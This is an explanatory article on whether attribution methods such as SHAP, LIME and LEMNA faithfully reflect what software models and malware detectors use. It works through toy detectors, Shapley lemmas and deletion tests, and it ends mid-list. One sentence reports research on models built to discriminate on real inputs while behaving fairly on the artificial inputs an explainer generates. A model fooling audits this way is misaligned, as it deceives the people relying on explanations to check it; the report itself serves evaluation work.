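# Evaluating Whether Feature-Attribution Explanations Reflect the Features a Software-Engineering Model Actually Uses

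## What does an attribution explanation of a software model claim?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Software engineers and security analysts use it on models that take programs as input. Some are code models, which predict something about source code, such as a good name for a method or the presence of a vulnerability. Others are detectors, which label a program malicious or benign. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a code token, an Android permission, a call to a system function or a statistic about the bytes of a file. A feature's score is its attribution, and the k features with the highest scores are the top-k features.

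People tend to read an attribution as a list of the model's reasons, which is correct only if the model relies on the high-scoring features. This is hard to check, partly because "relies on" has several meanings and the usual scores do not measure all of them.

### Two inputs and their explanations

In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on more than 14 million Java methods to predict a method's name from its body. One of their example methods takes an array of strings, creates a second array of the same length and loops over the elements. Inside the loop, `newArray[array.length - index - 1] = array[index];` puts each element in the mirrored position. The network gives the name reverseArray a probability of 77.34%. A parser first turns the code into a syntax tree, and the network's features are paths through that tree from one leaf to another, each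 stored with the values at its two ends. Even a short method yields many of these paths.

*Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) uses Drebin, a well-known malware detector that inspects an Android app without running it. Drebin looks for strings in the app's compiled code and in its manifest, the file that declares the app's components and permissions. The strings fall into eight sets, including requested permissions, suspicious API calls and network addresses. Drebin represents the app as a long vector, with a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 for each string it doesn't. Drebin's original classifier is linear. It adds the learned weights of all the strings present, plus a constant, and labels the app malware if the total is zero or more.

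Melis and colleagues list the ten most influential features under the linear classifier for an app from the SMSWatcher malware family. The permission SEND_SMS comes first, with 10.94% of the total relevance. It occurs in 53.89% of the malware in their data and 3.19% of the benign apps, so its high rank is unsurprising. Three of the app's own components follow at 9.72% each, although their names occur in only 0.04% of the malware. A filter called LAUNCHER, which lets the app start from the home screen, scores −6.26%, which counts towards "benign".

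### Where the scores come from

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random subsets of its features, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of nonzero coefficients to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and reports the coefficients as the attributions.

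SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the n features, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present or known. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

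where N is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in output when i joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the Shapley value is what a feature adds on average if the features arrive one at a time in random order. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, which is why practical versions work from samples. They also need a rule for filling in the features outside S, and that choice can decide whether a feature the model never reads gets credit.

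Integrated Gradients works on models with a usable gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′ that stands for absence, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the real input x. The score for feature i adds up the gradient along the way:

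$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The Integrated Gradients scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-feature example of why the whole path matters. Take f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with 0 as the baseline and 1 as the input. The output rises by about 0.993, but the curve flattens along the way and its slope at 1 is only 0.034. A score based on that slope alone would make the feature look nearly irrelevant, whereas Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993. On Android vectors, the path passes through unrealistic inputs, such as an app with 0.4 of a permission.

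Attention weights come from inside the model. In code2vec, the network turns each syntax path into a vector and then averages the vectors, using weights it has learned to compute. For a method that the network correctly names `contains`, the four heaviest paths have weights of 0.23, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07. Alon and colleagues treat these as the relative importance of each path. The weights describe a real step in the computation, but the network computes them without comparing the input to one that lacks the path, so they do not directly measure how the prediction would change without it.

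These methods work so differently that their results are unlikely to match. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking means little unless its user knows how the method defined an "absent" feature and which altered inputs it tried.

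### One score for two different rules

A malware detector that reads only two features shows what an attribution score can leave out. Feature A is the permission to send text messages, and feature B is a call that reads the contact list. The detector outputs 1 for malware and 0 for benign. The app under inspection has both features, and the baseline app has neither. A missing feature takes its baseline value, a set-up that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The detector might have learned either of two rules.

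| Features present | Output under "A and B" | Output under "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, A and B, there are two orderings, so the Shapley value of A is the average of the change in the model's output from adding A first and the change from adding A after B.

- Under "A and B", A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.
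- Under "A or B", A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

B gets ½ in both cases by the same sum. This result follows from two of the axioms behind the Shapley value. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is 1, and symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal shares.

If A is removed from the app, the output under "A and B" drops to 0 and the model classifies the app as benign. Under "A or B" the output stays the same, because B alone is enough to trigger the alarm. An analyst who has only the scores ½ and ½ cannot tell which outcome to expect. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes the general cause, which is that the Shapley value maps a function in which players interact to separate amounts, one per player. These amounts don't show the interaction, which is what distinguishes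 the two rules.

Other methods can run into the same problem. If the rules are extended smoothly to values between 0 and 1, with AB for "and" and A + B − AB for "or", Integrated Gradients also gives each feature ½ under both. A least-squares fit in the style of LIME, with the four rows of the table weighted equally, has coefficients of ½ and ½ for both rules and differs only in its constant term. If the weights instead fall very steeply as copies get further from the original, the coefficients move towards 1 each under "and" and 0 each under "or", so a LIME explanation depends on a setting that few readers will see. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input itself, which is the first step in Melis and colleagues' method for nonlinear detectors, gives 1 each under "and" and 0 each under "or". These scores match the effect of removing either feature in this example, but they add up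 to 2 under "and" and 0 under "or", while the prediction differs from the baseline by 1 in both cases.

The methods sometimes disagree on such small functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the minimum of two inputs, using values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

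### Three meanings of "uses a feature"

Under "A or B", feature A is sufficient for the prediction because an app with A counts as malware whether or not it has B. A is not necessary, since B alone gives the same prediction. Under "A and B", A is necessary but not sufficient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines both ideas for models in general. A feature value is necessary in the "but-for" sense if changing it alone would change the prediction. It is sufficient if holding it fixed guarantees the prediction under every setting of the other features. Few features of a realistic model fully meet either standard, so the paper also defines graded versions, which measure the fraction of situations in which each condition holds.

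They then tested the top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit. To test necessity, they changed only those features and looked for changes that altered the prediction. To test sufficiency, they held those features fixed and changed the rest. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, changing everything except the top three features altered the prediction more often than changing the top three. This comparison is somewhat lopsided because there were more than three other features. Still, if the top three had been sufficient, no prediction would have changed while they stayed fixed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) similarly found in its own experiments that many common methods do not reliably identify necessary or sufficient features.

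A feature can also be important for a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, which is different from its role in one prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that statisticians had long used the Shapley value in this global sense, to divide the variance that a linear regression explains among its predictors. A feature's local and global importance can differ completely. Suppose the toy detector follows "A and B", and every app in the dataset, malicious or benign, has B. A detector that ignored B would be exactly as accurate on that dataset, so B has no global importance. Yet B is necessary for every malware verdict the original detector gives. The LAUNCHER filter in Drebin's data is close to this case, appearing in 96.42% of benign apps and 93.56% of malware.

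"The model uses SEND_SMS" may mean that the verdict would change without the permission, that the permission is enough for the verdict, or that the detector would make more mistakes overall if it had never had access to the permission. Testing one of these claims does not show whether the others are true.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relies on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what human experts consider the right reason. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers often confuse the two, and that the confusion is dangerous when someone acts on the explanation. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

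The reverse case, an implausible explanation that is probably faithful, can be more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which no expert would accept as reasons because they have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have learned to use it. A test that scored explanations by their agreement with experts would have penalised LIME for exposing a real fault.

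Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot say whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Human annotations do not help either. In vulnerability detection, a security patch can show which lines were at fault, but not which lines the model relied on. Even a gain in users' performance is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, although the highlights have no connection to how the model decides.

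This is why there is normally no known correct answer to check an explanation against. The parameters of a large neural network do not contain a readable list of reasons, and experts can supply only their own reasons. However, a linear detector's weights can be inspected directly, and researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and see whether an attribution method finds it. For most models in use, researchers have to test explanations indirectly by altering the input, observing the output, and inferring what the model relied on.

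Indirect tests also rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase the highlighted features usually assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. The toy detector violates this assumption under both rules, because what A contributes depends on whether B is present. An altered input may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's behaviour on it may then mean little. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between an artefact of the altered data, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. However, axioms do not remove the difficulty, since the ½ and ½ above satisfy all of the Shapley axioms. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than classifying it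 as faithful or unfaithful. That seems the more workable standard for software models, where no method is likely to pass every test.

### How software-engineering researchers check their explanations

Researchers mostly check their explanations lightly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, October 2025) provides the widest count. It covers 108 studies published between 2012 and 2024, which include other kinds of explanation besides feature attribution.

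| How the study evaluated its explanations | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitatively only (anecdotes or user studies) | 34 | 31.5% |
| Quantitatively only | 26 | 24.1% |
| Both | 17 | 15.7% |
| Not at all | 31 | 28.7% |

Only 43 of the 108 studies measured the quality of their explanations quantitatively, and 59.3% of the 108 used no baseline technique for comparison. Even studies of the same task seldom used the same baselines. Of 14 studies on explainable vulnerability detection, eight compared against at least two baselines, but only two of the 14 had any baselines in common. Cao and colleagues attribute the lack of standard metrics to the absence of ground truth.

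Their grouping of the metrics is useful because it fairly closely matches the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They define "correctness" as agreement with the model and include measures such as the positive classification rate, which is the share of altered inputs that the model still puts in the expected class. Deletion tests produce measures of this kind. They define "coherence" as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs, and include top-k rankings as well as accuracy, precision and similar scores computed against reference answers. Going by the studies cited beside each metric, eight used one of the main correctness metrics and about twenty used a coherence metric. Researchers in this field have therefore measured agreement with human expectations considerably more often than agreement with the model.

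The correctness heading groups different kinds of measures. One of them, rank-biased overlap, compares the rankings from two explainers. Two explainers can agree and both mislead, as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients would on the toy detector if the analyst wanted to know what removing A does.

An earlier and much smaller review, *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023), also found little consistency in how its 24 papers evaluated explanations. Many offered only a visualisation, without evaluating it. One paper presented a transformer's attention weights as the importance of each token, with no evaluation. LIME was the most popular method for explaining an already trained model, and it also ranked highest in a survey of 50 software practitioners. This popularity is at best evidence that LIME's explanations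 are plausible.

Four kinds of test go further than this for code models and detectors. They measure different things, so an attribution method can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | Question it answers | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the highlighted features | Does the prediction change without them? | Faithfulness, in the sense of necessity |
| Find a key-feature set | What is the smallest part of the input that preserves the prediction when kept alone and changes it when removed? | Faithfulness, for a set of features taken together |
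| Compare the top-k features with known malicious behaviour | Do the highlighted features match what analysts know the malware does? | Plausibility |
| Trace evasions that transfer | When an input altered to fool one detector also fools another, do the alterations fall on the highlighted features? | Faithfulness, indirectly and across detectors |

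## Can an attribution credit a feature the model never uses?

Researchers need such tests partly because a correctly computed attribution can be unfaithful. Even an exact Shapley value can give a sizeable score to a feature the model ignores. If the model relies on a feature, adding a duplicate of that feature's column to the data can halve its score. Both effects depend on how the calculation fills in the features it treats as missing.

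### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

A trained detector accepts only complete inputs, so for each subset S of the features SHAP fills in the features outside S many times and averages the outputs. Interventional SHAP, which some papers call marginal, draws the missing values from the dataset without regard to the values in S. Conditional SHAP, which some call observational, draws them only from cases that match the input's values in S. In symbols,

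$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

where f is the model, x_S holds the values in S from the input under explanation, and the capital letters stand for random draws from the data. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of the difference between the conditional and interventional definitions. Two binary features always have the same value, 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second, so its average output is ½. When both features are 1, the output is 1, which leaves ½ to divide between them. Under the conditional definition, knowing either feature reveals the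 other, so whichever comes first in the ordering raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Averaged over both orderings, each feature gets ¼. Under the interventional definition, fixing the second feature has no effect on the first, so the second gets 0 and the first gets ½.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, approximates that expectation with interventional draws, assuming that the features are independent. When features are dependent, it therefore computes a different quantity from the one Lundberg and Lee defined.

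The score of ¼ for an ignored feature is consistent with the Shapley axioms. They guarantee a score of zero to a feature that never changes v, but the second feature does change v under the conditional definition. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a separate requirement, called Dummy, that a feature the model does not reference must get zero. Interventional SHAP meets this requirement, but conditional SHAP does not.

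### Four lemmas about Windows malware

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, worked out what this means for Windows malware detectors. These detectors use features extracted from Portable Executable files, the standard format for Windows programs, without running them. The features include a histogram of byte values, the entropy of the bytes (how random they look), readable strings, headers, sections and imported functions. They depend on each other because they all come from the same file. For example, packing a program (compressing or encrypting its code) changes its byte frequencies, entropy and strings together.

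The first of their four lemmas concerns interventional SHAP, which keeps some of a file's feature groups and replaces the rest with those of another file. In real files, the kept and replaced groups follow their joint distribution, but in the mixed inputs they follow the product of their separate distributions. The divergence between these distributions equals the mutual information between the kept and replaced groups, which is zero only if they are independent. When they are dependent, SHAP therefore runs the detector on inputs that are distributed differently from real files. For example, an input might combine a nearly uniform byte histogram with the low entropy of a file full of repeated bytes, although both statistics are supposed to describe the same bytes.

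Mohseni and colleagues describe these mixed inputs as combinations that no real executable would exhibit. The lemma doesn't establish this, because two distributions can differ while allowing the same combinations at different rates. The mismatch also changes a score only if the model's average output differs between the two distributions. Mohseni and colleagues measured the dependence between feature groups, but not how much the mixed inputs changed the scores.

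The second lemma is about redundant features under conditional SHAP. Suppose that any one of m features is enough to determine the same underlying factor, such as the type of packing, and that the detector reads only one of them. In a random ordering, whichever of the m features comes first gets all the credit for the factor. Each has a 1/m chance of coming first, so each gets 1/m of the credit, including the m − 1 features that the detector does not use. A feature worth 0.5 alone falls to 0.25 with one copy and to 0.1 with four. If the detector adds the contribution of an unrelated feature worth 0.2, two copies are enough to put the unrelated feature at the top of the ranking, since the original then gets only 0.167.

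Kumar and colleagues had already shown that a copy can also change the scores of features it does not duplicate. For the toy detector with the rule "A and B", suppose that each feature occurs independently in half of all apps. For an app with both features, conditional SHAP gives A and B 0.375 each. When an exact copy of B is added, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 0.417 to A and 0.167 each to B and its copy. B and its copy together get 0.333, which is less than B had alone.

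The third lemma covers proxy features, which are correlated with a feature the model uses but are not exact copies of it. Suppose a detector uses only the byte entropy B. Its mean output over the dataset is 0.5, and it outputs 1 for the file being explained. The data also contain a feature R that the detector does not use, perhaps a string that one packing tool leaves behind. Files with R tend to have high entropy, so the detector's mean output for them is 0.9.

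If R comes before B in the ordering, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 and earns 0.4. If it comes after B, it earns nothing, because the entropy alone fixes the output. Its average is 0.2. B earns 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it follows R, which averages to 0.3. The general formula for the unused feature is

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

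where g(B) is the detector's output. R's score therefore depends on how the detector's outputs are spread over the dataset, and the fourth lemma follows directly: the score can change sign if the dataset changes. Suppose that in another collection R occurs mostly in low-entropy programs, and the mean output among files with R is 0.2, while the overall mean is still 0.5. R now gets ½(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15.

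| | Conditional, mean of 0.9 with R | Conditional, mean of 0.2 with R | Interventional, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, R known | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, B known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of R | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Score of B | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The detector, the file and the output are the same in every column. An analyst who explained the file against last year's collection and then against this year's could see R change from a sign of malware to a sign of harmlessness. The scores in each column add up to 0.5, as they should, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

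### Duplicated features in a real detector

Mohseni and colleagues looked for these effects in EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS, three public datasets of features from malicious and benign Windows files. They trained detectors with LightGBM and XGBoost, two libraries that build a model from many decision trees. The AUC in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one, and precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious.

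| Dataset | LightGBM AUC | LightGBM precision | XGBoost AUC | XGBoost precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.943 |
| EMBER-2024 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| BODMAS | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

They argue that because the detectors are accurate, any later change in the SHAP scores must come from the explanation settings. Accuracy rules out a poor model, but accurate models can still differ from each other, so a change in the model could also change the scores.

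The mean absolute correlation between each pair of feature groups was used to measure dependence in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. The byte histogram, strings and byte entropy formed a cluster in both datasets, more strongly in BODMAS. This supports the premise of the lemmas.

The evidence from EMBER-2024 is weaker. For that dataset, Mohseni and colleagues measured interaction information, which is the information two feature groups give about the prediction jointly, minus the sum of what each gives alone. The highest values, around 0.20 bits, were among the groups that describe a file's layout, digital signature and imports. The layout and import groups may well be dependent, but this measure cannot establish the violation of independence that Mohseni and colleagues say undermines interventional SHAP, because independent features can also give more information together than separately. In the "A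 and B" detector above, A and B are fully independent, and their interaction information is about 0.19 bits.

For the main experiment, they added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and calculated how much of their SHAP credit the original features lost. With one copy per feature, the second lemma predicts a loss of 50%. Across 20 such pairs, the originals' total under LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%, and the copies received 2.262. As the number of added copies rose to 100, LightGBM's loss settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6%. XGBoost's loss was much less stable, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. The originals lost more than 80% of their credit in some feature groups and occasionally gained credit in others. Predictive performance did not change with either library.

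### Did the detector stay the same?

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the detector stayed the same and only the SHAP credit shifted. If so, SHAP gave about half the credit to features that the detector ignores. However, their description suggests that they refitted the detector after adding the copies.

A trained tree model splits only on columns that were present during training, so a column added later cannot enter any split. Yet Mohseni and colleagues explain LightGBM's plateau by saying that further copies enter "few or no splits", and they attribute XGBoost's instability to how it selects splits and breaks ties between duplicates. A library selects splits and breaks ties while fitting a model, so these explanations make sense only if the copies were present during training.

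The scores also support this conclusion. According to its documentation, the SHAP library's explainer for tree models offers an interventional method and a path-dependent method, which follows the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that both methods give a score of zero to a feature on which no tree splits, because the feature has no effect on either calculation. If the original detector had been the model explained, either method would have given the copies 0 instead of 2.262.

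A conditional estimator that models the joint distribution of all the columns separately from the trees could credit copies that a fixed detector does not use. Mohseni and colleagues do not describe such an estimator or name the SHAP variant they ran, so refitting is the more likely explanation, though their paper does not confirm it.

The close match between 0.495 and 0.50 doesn't settle the question either. If a learner picks at random between two identical columns, it will use each for about half of the relevant splits, and an entirely faithful attribution will divide the credit about equally. The larger experiments fit the lemma less well. With ten copies of a feature, the original should lose 91% of its credit, but it lost 40–50%. Under XGBoost the original sometimes gained credit, which should never happen if the lemma applies.

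If the detector was refitted, it uses the copies, since altering a copy alone can change the output, and SHAP would have been right to credit them. The experiment would still usefully show an analyst that the ranking of columns with the same content depends on arbitrary choices during training. But that is instability between models that perform equally well, not credit to unused features. An analyst can distinguish the two by keeping the original detector, adding columns that it ignores, and calculating the conditional scores with a separate model of the data.

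Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had done essentially this with a linear model of five-year mortality, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index, so interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. When Chen and colleagues included it among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero score and reduced the relative importance of the others. Refitting cannot explain the nonzero score, because the model had no coefficient for body mass index.

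Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had no effect on the output, yet conditional SHAP gave them nonzero scores. Some of this credit may come from sparse data rather than real correlation. If only one patient has a particular value for a feature, fixing that value leaves only that patient's data, so the feature appears to determine the output completely. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten features' scores identical. Windows malware data probably have a similar problem, because many of the features are continuous byte statistics.

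### The case for interventional SHAP

Lemmas 2 to 4 apply only to conditional SHAP, so one response is to use the interventional version whenever the question is what the model uses. Janzing and colleagues defend this choice with a causal argument that distinguishes a property of a real object from the number entered into the algorithm. In a real program, entropy and strings may share a cause such as packing, but each input to the algorithm is a separate cause of the output, and an analyst can set any of them by hand. Setting one input this way gives no information about the others, so the missing values should come from their usual distribution. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. On this view, KernelSHAP's "approximation" was already the right quantity, and estimating the conditional version more accurately makes the explanation worse.

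Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using as the reference for each feature's contribution its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional SHAP came closer to these reference values in simulations and on smartphone-sensor data. This result adds little to the causal argument, because for a linear model the reference formula is the interventional Shapley value.

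Chen and colleagues argue, more moderately, that the choice depends on the purpose. Their example of being "true to the model" is an applicant who wants to know why a bank's algorithm refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. Here too, that ranking has a mathematical advantage, because resetting a feature in such a model changes the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional score. The example still shows that changing a feature the model doesn't use will not help an applicant get a loan.

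To illustrate being "true to the data", they used gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They first fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. They then fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, and interventional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than it had with the Lasso. An attribution can therefore credit several correlated features either because the model uses them or because the explanation method spreads credit to features the model doesn't use. The duplicate experiment on EMBER-2018 leaves unclear which of these happened.

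Researchers still disagree about which version should be the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, also uses the conditional version but calls the choice "not a settled matter". Gnasso argues that the two versions estimate different quantities, which seems the best way to read Mohseni and colleagues' lemmas. Conditional SHAP measures what a feature reveals about the output. This can be useful, and Chen and colleagues suggest using it to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out. But such a score is not evidence that the model uses the feature.

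Interventional SHAP is therefore the better starting point for faithfulness, but it has limits. It always gives an unused feature a score of zero, but a feature that scores zero may still be in use. In a linear model, for example, even a heavily weighted feature scores zero if its value equals the average. Users may also not be running the interventional version, because the current SHAP library uses the path-dependent method for tree models when they don't supply background data. Filom and colleagues show that this method in general estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional value, and that it can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

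The off-distribution inputs in the first lemma are a more serious difficulty. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. Even when nobody intends to deceive, training does not prepare a malware detector to give sensible outputs for a file that combines one program's byte histogram with another's entropy, yet its output for that file counts as much in the average as its output for a realistic one.

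## Does the prediction change when the highlighted features are removed?

The most direct check on an attribution is to take away the features with the highest scores and run the model again. If the model relied on them, its output should change. A deletion test of this kind usually has six steps:

1. Run the model on the input and record its score for the predicted class, for example 0.98 for "malware".
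2. Rank the features by their attributions.
3. Replace the top k features with a value that stands for absence, such as 0 for an Android permission or a mask token for a word.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record the new score for the same class.
5. Repeat this for larger values of k and for many inputs, and average the results.
6. Do the same with k features picked at random.

The random comparison is necessary because most predictions break down once enough of the input has gone, whichever part it is.

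Insertion tests restore features instead of removing them. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from transcripts, starts with the top-ranked tokens masked, then restores them and measures whether the prediction recovers. It uses one ranking of the tokens that push towards the dementia label and another that orders tokens by the size of their score, regardless of direction. The choice of ranking matters for a feature such as LAUNCHER in the SMSWatcher app, which counts towards "benign". Removing LAUNCHER should raise the malware score, so it does not belong in a test where removal is expected to lower that score.

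Two standard measures summarise the results. If T is the set of top-k features and f is the model's score for the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(T)$$

where x∖T is the input without the top-k features and f(T) is the score when only those features remain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes sufficiency by masking every other token, adding the highlighted ones back one at a time and averaging the change in the prediction. The names are confusing, because a good explanation has high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency.

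Researchers need both measures because comprehensiveness tests whether the highlighted features are necessary for the prediction, while sufficiency tests whether they are enough to produce it on their own. If the toy detector's rule is "A and B", an explanation that ranks A first gets perfect comprehensiveness at k = 1 but the worst possible sufficiency. If the rule is "A or B", the two scores are reversed, although the detector uses A in both cases.

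Deleting features one at a time is even worse. If the detector computes "A or B" and ignores a third feature, C, removing any one of the three changes nothing, so they all score zero even though the detector uses A and B. Cumulative deletion separates them, because removing features in the order A, B, C brings the output to 0 after two removals, while the order A, C, B takes three. This fits the results for real text models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), where LIME and two variants of SHAP, which all remove features in groups, consistently beat single-feature deletion on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

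### LEMNA's three tests

Security researchers took up these ideas early. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attribution method for security models and three tests of whether it works. The method is like LIME, but it fits a mixture of linear models instead of one, so it can follow a curved decision boundary. It takes the attributions from the linear model that fits best near the input. It also limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ, so adjacent bytes of code tend to get similar scores.

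Guo and colleagues explained two kinds of model. The first finds where functions begin in compiled programs, reading up to 200 bytes at a time. They trained four of these networks, one for each compiler optimisation level, on a dataset of 2,200 programs. The second is a PDF malware detector with 135 features, built from about 10,000 files. For each explanation, they made three altered samples and calculated the positive classification rate (PCR), the share of samples that the model still puts in the original input's class, whether or not that class is malware. The last column of the table gives the PCR for LEMNA's top 25 features on programs compiled without optimisation.

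| Test | How to build the sample | PCR if the features matter | PCR with 25 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Remove the selected features from the input | Low | 5.79% |
| Augmentation | Copy the selected features into a random sample of the other class | High | 93.94% |
| Synthetic | Keep the selected features and give all others random values | High | 98.04% |

Even five features had a large effect. Removing the top five of 200 bytes cut the function detector's PCR to 25% or less, and synthetic samples with only five original features kept their class 85–90% of the time. Copying five features into a PDF of the other class changed the predicted class in 75% of cases. LEMNA outperformed both LIME and random selection by a wide margin on all three tests. On the PDF detector, LIME did no better than random selection.

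The tests complement each other. Under "A or B", the deduction test misses feature A, but the augmentation test detects it because adding A to any benign app changes the verdict to malware. An explanation that passes all three tests has therefore been checked for both necessity and sufficiency, at least on the altered samples.

Guo and colleagues' other evidence about the ranking is weaker than the deletion results. They compared the fitted model's output for each input with the original model's, and found a root mean square error of 0.01–0.03 for LEMNA and 0.12–0.18 for LIME. But a fitted model could match the original's output at that one point by returning a constant, which would rank no features.

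In *PhilaeX*, Lu and Thing (2022) reused the deduction and augmentation tests on PDF malware classifiers and reported higher fidelity for their own new method than for LIME and SHAP. Researchers who propose a method choose the settings for both that method and the ones they compare it with, so comparisons by researchers who are not promoting their own method are more informative.

### Six methods on four security systems

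Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, made such a comparison. They rebuilt four neural networks from earlier papers:

- Drebin+ detects Android malware from Drebin's features.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDFs, using the same 135 features as Guo and colleagues.
- DAMD detects Android malware from raw bytecode, with up to 520,000 instructions per app.
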